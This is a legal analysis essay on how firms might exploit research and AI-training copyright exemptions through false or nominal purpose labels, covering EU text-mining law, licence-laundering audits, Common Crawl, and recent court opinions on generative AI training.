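# Gaming research and AI-training exemptions with nominal purposes

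## What are purpose-based exemptions, and how can a label exploit them?

A purpose-based exemption is a rule that permits an otherwise forbidden act only if someone does it for a named purpose. Copyright law has many. EU law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital works to extract information such as patterns and correlations, provided that the copier had lawful access and the owner has not opted out. British law has a narrower exemption, which covers computational analysis for the "sole purpose" of non-commercial research. Japanese law requires that the use not be aimed at letting anyone enjoy what the work expresses. The United States has no list of approved purposes for this, but the first factor in fair use, its general defence to copyright infringement, is the purpose and character of the use. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI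 Training and Copyright Law*, compared these rules and found broad agreement that AI training should stay possible, but very little agreement on the terms. Data-protection law and AI safety law also have research exemptions.

Legislators tie exemptions to purpose because the same act of copying can have very different effects on an author's income. A linguist who copies ten thousand novels to count the verbs doesn't reduce the novelists' sales, but a company that copies the same novels to avoid buying them for its staff does. The copied files are identical, so only the purpose distinguishes the two cases, and the person who wants the exemption usually knows the most about that purpose.

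This gives copiers a reason to label ordinary copying as research or AI training. They can change only the description, or they can add a small amount of real research or training to make it literally true. Whether this succeeds depends on the purpose test, which is the wording and method a law uses to decide whether an act really serves the named purpose. If the test requires only that some mining took place, almost anyone can pass. If copiers must show why they made the copies and what else they do with them, fewer will pass, but courts will have far more to establish.

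### How AI development copies works

The right at stake is the reproduction right, the copyright owner's exclusive right to authorise or forbid copying. The EU version covers copies "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent", in whole or in part. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, starts from that wording in advising the EU's Court of Justice on its first case about generative AI. Margoni and Kretschmer (2022), in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, note that the right covers copies in a computer's cache memory and in satellite decoders, and even the transfer of ink from a paper poster onto canvas. Eleven consecutive words can be original enough for protection. The EU has a closed list of exceptions to the right, which courts must read narrowly. Analysing a book by computer requires copying it first, and that copy needs the owner's permission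 or an exception even if nobody reads it.

Margoni and Kretschmer think extracting information from a work should need no exception at all, because copyright traditionally protects expression and leaves facts free. This is a strong argument against the breadth of the right, but accepting it would not solve the problem of labels. Someone would still have to decide whether a given collection of copies existed for extraction or for reading.

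According to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), more than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, and most of them challenge training. The term "training" loosely covers a long process in which developers copy works at several points. The U.S. Copyright Office describes this process in detail in the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

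Developers first collect data by scraping websites with automated tools, buying licences, or downloading ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Some have used shadow libraries, online collections of books or papers copied without permission. A developer that calls its data "publicly available" may mean only that the files were on the internet. The Pile, a dataset that developers have used for a number of language models, contains both Wikipedia, whose text often carries an open licence, and Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

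Developers then remove duplicates and low-quality material, strip out "next" buttons and sometimes the author's name, and merge what is left with other collections. LAION-5B, an image dataset, began as 50 billion pairs of images and captions, about 90% of which its developers discarded. Every download, transfer between storage systems, change of format and filtered subset is another copy. Deleting the files later does not affect whether the copying infringed copyright. Large developers often keep the files for future projects, so a collection gathered for one purpose remains available for others.

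Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start random. The developer runs examples through the model, measures how far the results fall from the expected ones, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. To do this, the developer copies the whole dataset to fast storage, then makes temporary copies of works in batches as the model processes them. Whether the temporary copies last long enough to infringe under US law depends on the hardware and software, but this may matter little in practice because the developer also makes so many longer-lived copies.

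It is harder to say whether the finished model is itself a copy. Some models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, or nearly so. Lemley and Cooper report that a German court found a copy of song lyrics inside ChatGPT, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the claimant's pictures. US courts, they report, have not yet addressed the question. They expect courts to find a copy of a particular work only if someone can extract it without much difficulty. The answer matters at deployment, when a developer uses the model or gives it to others. Anyone who downloads a model's weights copies them, but the U.S. Copyright Office's view is that this infringes only if the weights have retained substantial protected expression.

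Retrieval is distinct from training, although both involve feeding text to a model. In retrieval, a system fetches works when a user asks a question so that the model can answer from them, and the model's weights do not change. The developer may copy material into a database beforehand, or the system may collect it from a search engine or website on the spot. Both routes involve copying. The distinction matters in the case before the EU court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Hungarian web publisher Like Company accused Google of training its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and of reproducing them through the Gemini chatbot, which gathers information from the web in real time. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court to answer the questions about the chatbot but decline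 those about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles.

An exemption for one of these steps does not necessarily cover the next. The Copyright Office argues that different uses during development and deployment require separate consideration, relying on the US Supreme Court's remark that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. But a firm that depends on a label needs a single exempt use to excuse everything else it does with the files.

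### False labels, nominal uses and research that companies later exploit

People who complain about abused exemptions often mean quite different kinds of conduct, and much of the argument goes wrong because they use one word for all of them.

The simplest case is a false label, where a firm says it copied for research or training but did neither. Because the claim is factual, disclosed files, computing bills or staff testimony can expose it. But developers and data intermediaries hold the evidence. After examining forty laws, judgments and policy documents, Kochetkov (2026) notes in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that rightholders have no independent means of inspecting a training collection.

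In a nominal use, the firm truthfully says that it trains a model, but the training is trivial, and the firm does it mainly to qualify for the exemption, not for its own sake. Proof that training took place therefore doesn't settle whether the exemption should apply. Formally, the firm has mixed purposes, since one act of copying serves both an exempt and a non-exempt purpose, and a court has to decide how much weight to give the exempt one. It helps to ask whether the firm would have made the copies if nobody could read them, and whether it would have trained the model if no exemption depended on it.

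The choice of nominal use also matters. Stober and Dornis argue that training a generative model falls outside text and data mining because the developer wants to imitate the data rather than discover anything about it. They do count classification, such as sorting recordings by instrument or key, as clear mining. Margoni and Kretschmer read the EU definition more broadly, as covering most machine learning. A firm looking for a nominal purpose can avoid this dispute by training a small classifier that sorts books by genre, which costs little and fits the definition on either reading.

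False labels and nominal uses are both plainly gaming. Owners give up control over some copying so that the public gets research or new technology in return, but in these cases the public gets little or nothing of value.

Genuine research that companies later exploit is much harder to judge. A university or non-profit body collects works, does research that it wanted to do anyway, and publishes a dataset or model. A company then builds a product on it. Nobody has misdescribed anything, but the owners of the works may still receive no licence fee for a commercial product built on them, just as if the research label had been false.

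Several rightholder groups call this "data laundering". The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI companies fund research institutions to build datasets, and sometimes models, and then turn the results into proprietary products. But the American Intellectual Property Law Association said that the source of funding plays no meaningful role in fair use. The Digital Media Licensing Association, whose members make their living from licences, also thought the source should make no significant difference, because for-profit technology companies fund so much research.

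The Office declined to judge whether copying is commercial by the organisation's status. A company's research arm might train a model with a novel design and publish a paper, and the copying could be too loosely connected to any profit to count as commercial. A non-profit that sells subscriptions to its dataset is engaged in commerce despite its status. When several organisations handle the same material, the Office would examine the financial relationships between them.

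That seems right, but it leaves open when to judge the purpose. If courts judge it at the moment of copying, real research qualifies for the exemption, and a company can arrange in advance to receive the copies afterward. If courts instead consider how the copies are eventually used, researchers become answerable for what strangers do with their published work, and open publication, an ordinary part of science, becomes a legal risk. The best available sign of gaming is probably a prior arrangement, such as payment tied to delivery of the collection or a promise of exclusive access.

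The company's legal risk also depends on whether it receives a dataset or a finished model. A company that receives a dataset has to copy it to train on it, and must itself justify that copying. If it receives a finished model instead, it copies only the weights, and if those contain no copies of the works, it may have no reproduction to justify. Laundering through a model is therefore safer for the company than laundering through a dataset. How much safer depends on whether a model is a copy, an unsettled question that Lemley and Cooper discuss.

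### One million e-books

Suppose a firm copies one million e-books so its staff can search and read them. It then trains a small model on the copies, but nobody uses the model. When the publishers object, the firm says it copied the books for AI training.

The label is not false, because the firm did train a model, but the training is a nominal use. If the firm had trained nothing, it would be lying. If its main product were a language model and an employee occasionally opened one of the books, its purposes would be mixed, but the training would not be nominal. Without the model, the firm would have little defense for copying the books. The Copyright Office observes that a student could not rely on fair use to copy every book in a library to learn from them, and the firm's employees are in much the same position.

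The example has three variants, which differ in where the books come from.

In variant A, the firm has lawful access to the e-books because it bought them or subscribes to a service that supplies them, but the purchase or subscription terms do not allow it to build a shared library of copies. Since the access is lawful, the dispute is only about purpose.

In variant B the books come from a shadow library, so a court has to consider whether an acceptable purpose can make up for an unlawful source. The Copyright Office believes that knowing use of pirated works should weigh against fair use but not settle the matter. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag had cautioned the Office against making lawful access an absolute rule, partly because banning academic research with illegal collections would do little for copyright owners. That concern is about scholars,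 and it is hard to see how it helps a firm that wanted a reading library.

In variant C, the firm funds a non-profit that collects the books. The non-profit can point to its research mission, and the firm can say that it took nothing from any publisher, although it still copies the books when it receives them. If the non-profit exists mainly to supply the firm, it is a cover for the firm's copying. If it has a research programme that would continue without the firm's money, variant C belongs with the disputed cases of exploited research.

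### When a label pays

A firm that considers a label is making a bet, and simple arithmetic shows when the bet is a good one. All the figures here are invented. A licence for the million e-books costs 10 million. The token training costs 0.1 million. If the firm claims the exemption and loses, it pays the price of the licence plus 5 million, which makes 15 million. Let q be the chance that the claim succeeds, and assume for the moment that the publishers always detect the copying. The expected cost of copying under the label, in millions, is then

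0.1 + 15(1 − q).

The label is cheaper than the licence when the expected payment is below 10 million, which happens when q is above 0.34. A firm with an even chance in court would pay 7.6 million on average, 2.4 million less than the licence.

Copying without offering an excuse costs 15 million for certain. The label is cheaper than this whenever 15q exceeds 0.1, which means q is above about 0.007, or one chance in 150.

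If the label's chance of working is between 0.007 and 0.34, a firm that is still free to choose buys the licence. A firm that has already made the copies, or that cannot get a licence at any price, trains the token model, because spending 100,000 gives it some chance of avoiding a bill of 15 million. Above 0.34, the exemption leads firms that would have bought a licence to copy instead.

Many weak training claims in the courts would therefore not show that an exemption was causing infringement, because some of the firms making them would have copied anyway. A better purpose test can also work even if weak claims keep reaching the courts. If it reduced q from 0.5 to 0.2, firms with a free choice would go back to buying licences, but those that had already copied would keep making the same claims. To make those claims unprofitable, courts would have to reject more than 99 in 100 of them.

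The gap between the two thresholds equals the penalty divided by the total bill for a failed claim, here 5/15, or one third. With no penalty, both thresholds are 0.01, so a firm with barely more than one chance in a hundred does better to copy and claim than to buy a licence. With a penalty of 20 million, the thresholds are about 0.003 and 0.67. Heavier penalties lead more firms to buy licences, but they also make the label slightly more attractive to firms that have already copied. Raising the cost of a qualifying use raises both thresholds, so both groups of firms need a stronger case before the label is worth its price. If only a real training programme costing 2 million could qualify, the thresholds would be 0.13 and 0.47 at the original penalty.

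Guaranteed detection is the least realistic of these assumptions, given what Kochetkov says about who holds the evidence, and an internal library is especially easy to hide. If the publishers discover only half of such libraries, copying with no excuse costs 7.5 million on average, which is already less than the licence, so the firm is tempted even without a label. The label is worth buying as insurance once q passes about 0.013. With these figures, once the chance of detection falls below roughly two thirds, the licence is no longer the cheapest option for any value of q, so a stricter purpose test alone will not make the firm buy one.

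The value of q should be lower in variant B than in variant A wherever an unlawful source counts against the copier. In variant C, it depends heavily on whether the publishers can find out who paid the non-profit body and what the payment was for.

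## What evidence is there that research and training labels are misused?

There is plenty of evidence that licence terms get lost as datasets pass from researchers to companies, and some evidence that a non-profit archive now supplies much of the AI industry. But nobody appears to have documented a firm that trained a model merely to excuse its copying, and no court appears to have found one yet.

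### Meta's video model

In September 2022 Meta announced Make-A-Video, a system that generates videos from text. Willison (2022) reported in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos* that the model appeared to have learned from ten million preview clips scraped from Shutterstock, a stock footage company, and published a search engine for them. The clips came from a dataset called WebVid-10M and still had their watermarks. Meta had also used ten million clips from a Microsoft Research Asia collection, which drew on more than three million YouTube videos. The writer Andy Baio discussed Willison's finding in an essay on what Baio called "AI data laundering", accusing academic and non-profit researchers of shielding technology companies from accountability.

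The facts are solid, because Meta's own paper identified the datasets, but they are weaker as proof of laundering. Meta had announced the model but not yet released it, so it could fairly call the work research at that point. Half of the footage came through another company's laboratory, and no university acted as an intermediary between YouTube and Meta. Evidence that Meta had arranged for someone else to collect the clips would make this look much more like gaming, but none has come to light.

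Companies may also use academic datasets simply because academics make most of the datasets available. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced 3,916 public datasets to their sources by hand and found that universities and other academic organisations accounted for 71% of the video releases. A company looking for public video data will usually end up with an academic collection, whether or not it wants the protection of a research label. Academic researchers also discovered that models improve with larger and more varied datasets, and companies began using such datasets once the approach showed promise.

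### Licences that disappear

The largest numbers come from audits of licences, the terms on which owners let others use their work. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a language model to particular tasks. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, ignoring any that covered only the accompanying code. They then compared their results with the listings on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where developers look for data.

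GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Annotators reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%. The listed terms were looser than the real ones for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code.

Only 80 of the datasets had academic-only terms, the audit's closest category to a research label. Hugging Face listed four of these correctly. It gave no terms for 65 and showed nine as open to commercial use and two as non-commercial.

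The errors mostly make datasets look freer than they are. Hugging Face showed 122 of the 432 academic-only and non-commercial datasets as open to commercial use, but showed only three of the 856 open datasets as restricted. Deliberate laundering would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary misunderstanding. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Most software licences are permissive, meaning they allow nearly any use as long as the user keeps the notices, so this mistake would also make datasets look freer than they are.

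Some of the restrictions have little to do with research. Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms of use as non-commercial because they forbid using the output of its models to build competing ones. A later audit by Longpre and colleagues found that only 21% of the text, by volume, had a non-commercial licence, while 99.8% had some non-commercial restriction at its source. The 99.8% figure has the same problem, because the source was often a commercial model whose owner didn't want competitors. A developer who ignores that restriction may be breaching OpenAI's terms, but hasn't abused a research exemption.

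A group at Queen's University in Canada traced licences from datasets to models and then to the programs that use them (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*). They selected 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for code that loaded them, which led to 136,375 software projects. They then used automated rules to check whether the licences at each end of a link were compatible. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% broke these rules. When they used the European Commission's compatibility table instead, the figure was 3.2%.

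Most of that gap comes from licences written for AI models, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance and usually require anyone who builds on the model to pass the terms on. The Commission's table doesn't account for these licences. In 85% of the violations, a project had replaced one of them with a permissive licence. That may well breach rules about how people use a model, but it isn't evidence of why anyone copied the training data.

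Among the ten most common violations, those where a project dropped a non-commercial condition add up to about 12,600 links, or 3.5% of all the links checked. The same sum for links between datasets and models gives about 6%. These figures probably measure the loss of research-type restrictions better than the headline 35.5%, though they still don't show whether anyone dropped the terms on purpose.

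*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest audit, traced 232,270 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but every category of licence with stricter obligations survived in less than 7%. The dataset wukong100m prohibits commercial use and derivative works, but none of the 89 models trained on it kept those restrictions.

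Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", a term they apply to any loss or replacement of terms, whatever the motive. The contrast between 95.1% and 7% is also weaker evidence of evasion than it looks. In the group's 2025 study, about 91% of the licences on the software projects were permissive. If developers put their usual licence on everything they publish, chains will nearly always end with a permissive licence, whatever licence they began with. This could happen without anyone reading a licence or deciding to evade one.

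*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) provides fairly direct evidence of carelessness with licences. It covers only supply chains in which every licence was permissive. In these chains, 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text, which the licences require. People who want to give their work away gain nothing by leaving the text out. Programmers have had decades to form the habit of including it, and 74.2% of the software projects on GitHub had both the text and a copyright notice.

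The clearest false label in these audits, on the pirated book collection Books3, was a false claim about permission rather than purpose. According to Jewitt and colleagues, Books3 circulated under the MIT licence, a standard permissive software licence, although the books' owners had granted no such rights.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a developer who takes data under an academic-only or non-commercial licence makes a binding promise, and may be liable for breaking it even if a copyright exception covers the copying. The argument is weaker against a company that receives the files third-hand with the licence already missing, because that company may never have agreed to the terms.

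It's also unclear how much such a condition protects authors. Mahari and colleagues point out that dataset creators often just download and compile text other people wrote. If a university scrapes a novel and marks the dataset "research only", the novelist hasn't agreed to either the research or the commercial use. A company that ignores the label breaks the university's terms, but the novelist would have much the same complaint without the label.

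### Common Crawl

Common Crawl, which has archived web pages since 2007, is the best-documented case of a non-profit research resource that serves companies. In *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, an investigation for The Atlantic, Reisner (2025) accused it of supplying AI companies with articles that publishers sell by subscription, and of apparently lying to publishers about this. Common Crawl had agreed to remove material from The New York Times and a group of Danish publishers, but The Atlantic found that articles from both were still available.

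Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, denied the accusations in *Setting the Record Straight*, writing that the crawler collects only publicly accessible pages, never logs in to a site, and obeys robots.txt, the file in which site owners list what crawlers should not visit. Editing the archive's files after publication would break them, so Common Crawl handles a removal request by excluding the pages from later crawls and making them inaccessible through its public search tools.

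Both accounts of the paywalls could be true. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to hide it, so a crawler that doesn't run the script can receive the whole text without logging in or bypassing a barrier. Skrenta seems to concede much of the publishers' complaint about removal. If the old files can't change, they still contain the articles, and hiding those articles from a search tool does little to stop a developer who downloads the files in bulk.

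Common Crawl's archive has clearly been used commercially. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that The New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early large language model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both donated money to Common Crawl. Skrenta replies that a family foundation paid for almost everything for over fifteen years, that AI companies' donations cover a small fraction of costs, and that no donor controls what the archive collects or removes.

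The research use is just as real. Common Crawl told a British government consultation on copyright and AI that more than 10,000 academic papers had cited its archive. The archive long predates the market for language-model training data, and Common Crawl openly says that it serves developers. This seems to be neither a false label nor a case of a company setting up a research body as cover.

Publishers' better argument is about what Common Crawl does now that it knows who uses its archive. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for newspapers and magazines, sent it a letter on behalf of publishers including CNN, NBC and USA Today. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) puts the number of publishers at twenty. According to the group's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, it wants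 Common Crawl to prohibit AI uses in its terms and to remove publishers' content on request. The group accuses the archive of "straying from its original purpose", and so more or less accepts that the original purpose was genuine.

In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging that Common Crawl actively markets its data to for-profit companies, knowing that they will copy protected articles to build competing products. Tobitt reports that Common Crawl's director declined to comment on the letter specifically. If the allegation is right, a law that applies a purpose test only when pages are first collected would not cover most of what the publishers object to, because the pages may have entered the archive years before any AI company wanted them.

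### Why nominal training is hard to find

The models in these audits had users, and Common Crawl's archive had readers and researchers, whereas a model trained only as an excuse would have no users.

The audits could hardly have found a token model like the e-book firm's. The 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues traced only models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face. For the audit of permissive licences, Jewitt and colleagues started from models with at least one like and kept only those that a working program used, directly or through a derived model. The July 2026 audit also required every chain to end in an application. These filters are sensible, but they would exclude the e-book firm's model. The firm would also have no reason to publish the model, and if it did, it could omit the training data from the description. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

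Even a complete list of models and datasets would not show why a firm trained a model. An investigator would need to know when the firm decided to train it, whether anyone ran it, and how often the staff opened the books. Only the firm has those records. A lawsuit could force it to produce them, but copyright owners have mostly sued large AI developers, whose training is obviously not a pretence. A case may also settle before a court addresses the purpose of the training.

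The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that these labels are rarely misused. There is still some reason to think misuse is rare, because a false label helps a firm only if somebody finds the copies, and by then it may be too late to train a model that makes the label convincing. The first clear case will probably involve a firm whose computing records show that it began training after the publishers complained.

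## What does the EU's general text-mining exception allow?

Any company in the EU may copy works for text and data mining without paying for a licence, if it meets the conditions in Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. A firm with a token model would rely on this exception because Article 3 has better terms but covers only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Each member state has its own version of Article 4, such as section 44b of the German copyright act, and national courts interpret that version in the light of the Directive.

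### What counts as mining

The Directive defines mining as any automated technique "aimed at" analysing digital text and data "in order to" produce information. The definition, which Szpunar quotes in full, gives patterns, trends and correlations as examples. It sets no minimum scale, and the information doesn't have to be new, useful or interesting. A classifier that sorts a million novels by genre meets the definition even if its results are inaccurate.

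In the definition, "aimed at" and "in order to" describe the technique, not the user's purpose. A program can be aimed at finding correlations even if its owner only wants a legal excuse. A firm therefore falls outside the definition if it did no mining at all, but a nominal use is enough to meet it.

### Whether mining must be the only purpose

Article 4, adopted in 2019, exempts copies made "for the purposes of" mining, but doesn't include the word "sole". An older EU rule suggests that the omission is significant, because legislators had already used that word to limit an exception. The 2001 Information Society Directive exempts temporary technical copies only if their "sole purpose" is to enable a network transmission or a lawful use. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) reports that Google pleaded both exceptions in the Like Company case.

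The exception does not require mining to be the sole purpose of a copy, so a firm that copies partly for mining and partly for reading can reasonably argue that it qualifies. But the exception applies to each copy separately. Suppose the firm copies a novel to a server, then to a training machine, then to an employee's tablet. The argument may work for the server copy, which serves both purposes, but it doesn't work for the tablet copy, which isn't used for mining.

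Timing causes a similar problem. If the firm builds its library in January and trains a model in June, after the publishers complain, it is hard to see how the January copies were made for the purposes of mining. The working copies made in June might qualify, but the publishers' complaint is about the January copies.

EU law also has a general doctrine against abuse that closely fits nominal uses. In Emsland-Stärke (2000), a German company had exported potato products to Switzerland, collected an export subsidy, and brought the goods straight back. The Court of Justice held that a claimant abuses EU law if it meets a rule's formal conditions without serving the rule's purpose and has created those conditions artificially to gain an advantage. In Kratzer (2016), the Court extended the idea to someone who applies for a job only to claim compensation for discrimination. A firm that trains a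 model only to claim an exception is doing much the same thing. But nobody appears to have invoked the doctrine against text mining, and publishers who did would have to prove the firm's intention, mostly from records the firm controls.

### Lawful access

The copier must have lawful access to the works. Under the Directive's recitals, explanatory passages that help courts interpret it, lawful access includes subscriptions, open-access publication and anything freely available online. The copier does not also need permission to copy, since anyone with that permission would not need the exception.

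KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that Szpunar takes the condition to exclude obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and any copying that circumvents technical protection. The word "obviously" leaves some room for argument. A developer who found Books3 inside a larger collection, with its false MIT licence, might not have known where the books came from. Someone who downloads directly from the shadow library has a much weaker excuse.

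### The opt-out

Owners can exclude their works from Article 4 by expressly reserving the right to mine them. The reservation should be machine-readable if the works are publicly available online. Under the recitals, a contract term or a declaration is acceptable for other works.

Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google's own control, Google-Extended, as suitable ways to opt out. In Szpunar's view, even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. The Hamburg appeal court applied a stricter standard in a case about the LAION dataset. According to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the court required an opt-out that machines can interpret and not merely detect, and the claimant failed to show that a reservation in ordinary language met this standard in 2021. The two positions are similar in that both depend on what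 software can do. Language models now read terms of use easily, so a sentence that had no effect in 2021 may well be a valid opt-out today.

Owners have a harder problem when other people host their works. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers and publishers, put a reservation for its whole repertoire in the legal notice on its website and required its online licensees to declare one too. But song lyrics appear on many sites that GEMA doesn't control, and a crawler visiting those sites won't find GEMA's notice there.

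People on opposite sides of the argument agree that the current opt-out system works badly. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) complains that there is no agreed standard, that crawlers ignore existing tools such as robots.txt, and that those who want to comply struggle to work out who owns what. It calls for an official standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out model as a workable compromise but also calls for standardised machine-readable reservations. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, objects to the model itself because it puts the burden on owners to refuse. KIberblick reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training, though it does not cover retrieval.

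Despite its faults, the opt-out is a good defence against firms that claim a nominal purpose. A publisher that has validly opted out doesn't have to prove why a firm copied its books, because the Article 4 exception no longer covers those books for any purpose.

### How long the copies may stay

Article 4 lets the copier keep the copies "for as long as is necessary" for mining. Germany's version of the exception adds an explicit duty to delete them afterwards. Article 3 lets research organisations keep copies to verify their results, but Article 4 has no provision on verification.

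This condition probably hurts a reading library most. Suppose that the e-book firm finishes mining after a week of training its classifier, but the staff want the books for years. The publishers would have to prove only that the mining has stopped and the files still exist. They can prove both from server records, without having to establish what the firm's managers intended.

The firm could reply that it plans to train again. For a large developer this can be true, since it may need the same text for its next model, and the Directive doesn't make clear whether "necessary" refers to a single project or a continuing programme. The e-book firm could try to exploit this ambiguity by retraining its classifier every month. At the invented price of 0.1 million per run, the runs would take more than eight years to cost as much as the 10 million licence. A court would then have to decide whether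 "necessary" covers any runs the firm chooses or only mining that somebody has a reason to do. The first reading would leave the limit with almost no effect, and the rule that courts read exceptions narrowly favours the second.

Even during a real training run, permission to keep a file for mining does not extend to sharing it with colleagues. Reading doesn't infringe copyright, but opening a file on another device copies it, and that copy needs its own justification.

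### Does mining include generative training?

A genre classifier clearly counts as text mining. The main dispute in the European lawsuits is whether training a generative model also counts, and the answer affects how much real AI development a purpose test has to allow for.

On 3 November 2026 Szpunar advised the Court of Justice that it is, as a rule. An Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun deliberating but haven't set a date for judgment. Szpunar's view on training is also weaker than an ordinary opinion, because it concerns questions that Szpunar told the Court not to answer. One reason was the lack of evidence about Google's training data. The other was that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that the press publishers' right covers. That right is separate from copyright, and *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2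 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles. Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of the views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and could be refined in later cases.

Szpunar first found that training involves copying, so a developer needs an exception. He then interpreted the exception by its wording, context and purpose. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, he concluded that developers may, as a general rule, freely use protected works to train a large language model. They still need lawful access to the works, and rightholders can still opt out.

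Defenders of the broad reading argue from the wording that training estimates probabilities from a body of text, and that a probability is information about patterns and correlations. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* makes this argument for both collecting the works and copying them during training. There is also an argument from context. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to respect Article 4 opt-outs, which would be strange if Article 4 had nothing to do with training them. Italy has written the broad reading into its copyright statute, although an Italian statute can't settle what an EU directive means. According to Euroconsumers (2026), the Italian law confirms that the existing exceptions apply to mining through AI models, including generative ones, and doesn't create a new exception.

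Critics reply that legislators in 2019 weren't thinking about generative AI. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, points out that the Directive predates the public release of ChatGPT, and has asked the European Commission to find a way of paying authors. The European Parliament's *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, finds a "legal mismatch" between training and the mining exceptions. Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament, called the AI Act's reference to the Directive "inadequate" in a draft report, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* This argument has some force, but the Directive's definition of text and data mining covers "any" automated analytical technique, and legislators usually choose such a broad word because they can't predict what people will invent.

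A better objection relies on the three-step test, the treaty rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm its owner. The Directive makes this test a condition of Article 4. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that no mining exception covers all of AI training in every case, and that one that did would fail the test. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* reaches a similar conclusion for generative uses, partly because a model's output can replace the works it learned from.

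Szpunar went through all three steps and found no reason to read Article 4 more narrowly. His conclusion is more surprising because, according to Schrepel (2026) in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, he accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce the income from it. Szpunar also notes that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs, and that copyright doesn't protect anyone from competition as such. Schrepel counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion, and 18 of them cite no source.

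The concession about licences is less damaging than it may seem. Anyone can sell a licence for a use that might be illegal, so if such a market were enough to defeat an exception, owners could abolish exceptions by offering licences. But the evidence on how much authors lose is limited, and that evidence should matter for the third step. The judges could reasonably accept Szpunar's reading of the definition and still want to know more about the harm.

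Biga's defence is that authors keep their rights over what a trained model produces, so they can also be protected after the training stage. This works fairly well for a language model with a public chatbot, but not for a reading library, because the employees read the input and the model's output is irrelevant.

### Lyrics inside a model

The Munich Regional Court had already taken a narrower view of one part of training. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), its judgment in GEMA v OpenAI, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search in their custom agents and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were. The chatbot answered with altered versions of the lyrics. The court compared these with the originals and found that OpenAI's models had memorised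 the songs. It held that a memorised text is a copy even if it exists only as numbers spread through the model's weights, and ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models and in its answers. The case is now before the Munich appeal court.

OpenAI relied on the text-mining exception in court and lost. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* explains that the judges read the exception as covering temporary analysis, not lasting copies embedded in a model. They refused to extend it by analogy because memorisation interferes with the owner's right to exploit the work.

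Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much of training this leaves exempt. Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK* reads the judgment as accepting that the exception generally covers mining for AI training. But according to a headnote that an editor added to the published judgment, the exception covers copies made while assembling the training data but not copies made in training the model, because the latter do not serve only to prepare for mining.

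That "only" could matter for nominal uses. If a copy must serve nothing except mining, a German court could reject the e-book library without considering the retention limit. But one word in an editor's summary is weak support for that reading. The court was considering lyrics that remained in a finished model after the analysis ended, and its reasoning fits that situation better than it fits a general rule about mixed purposes.

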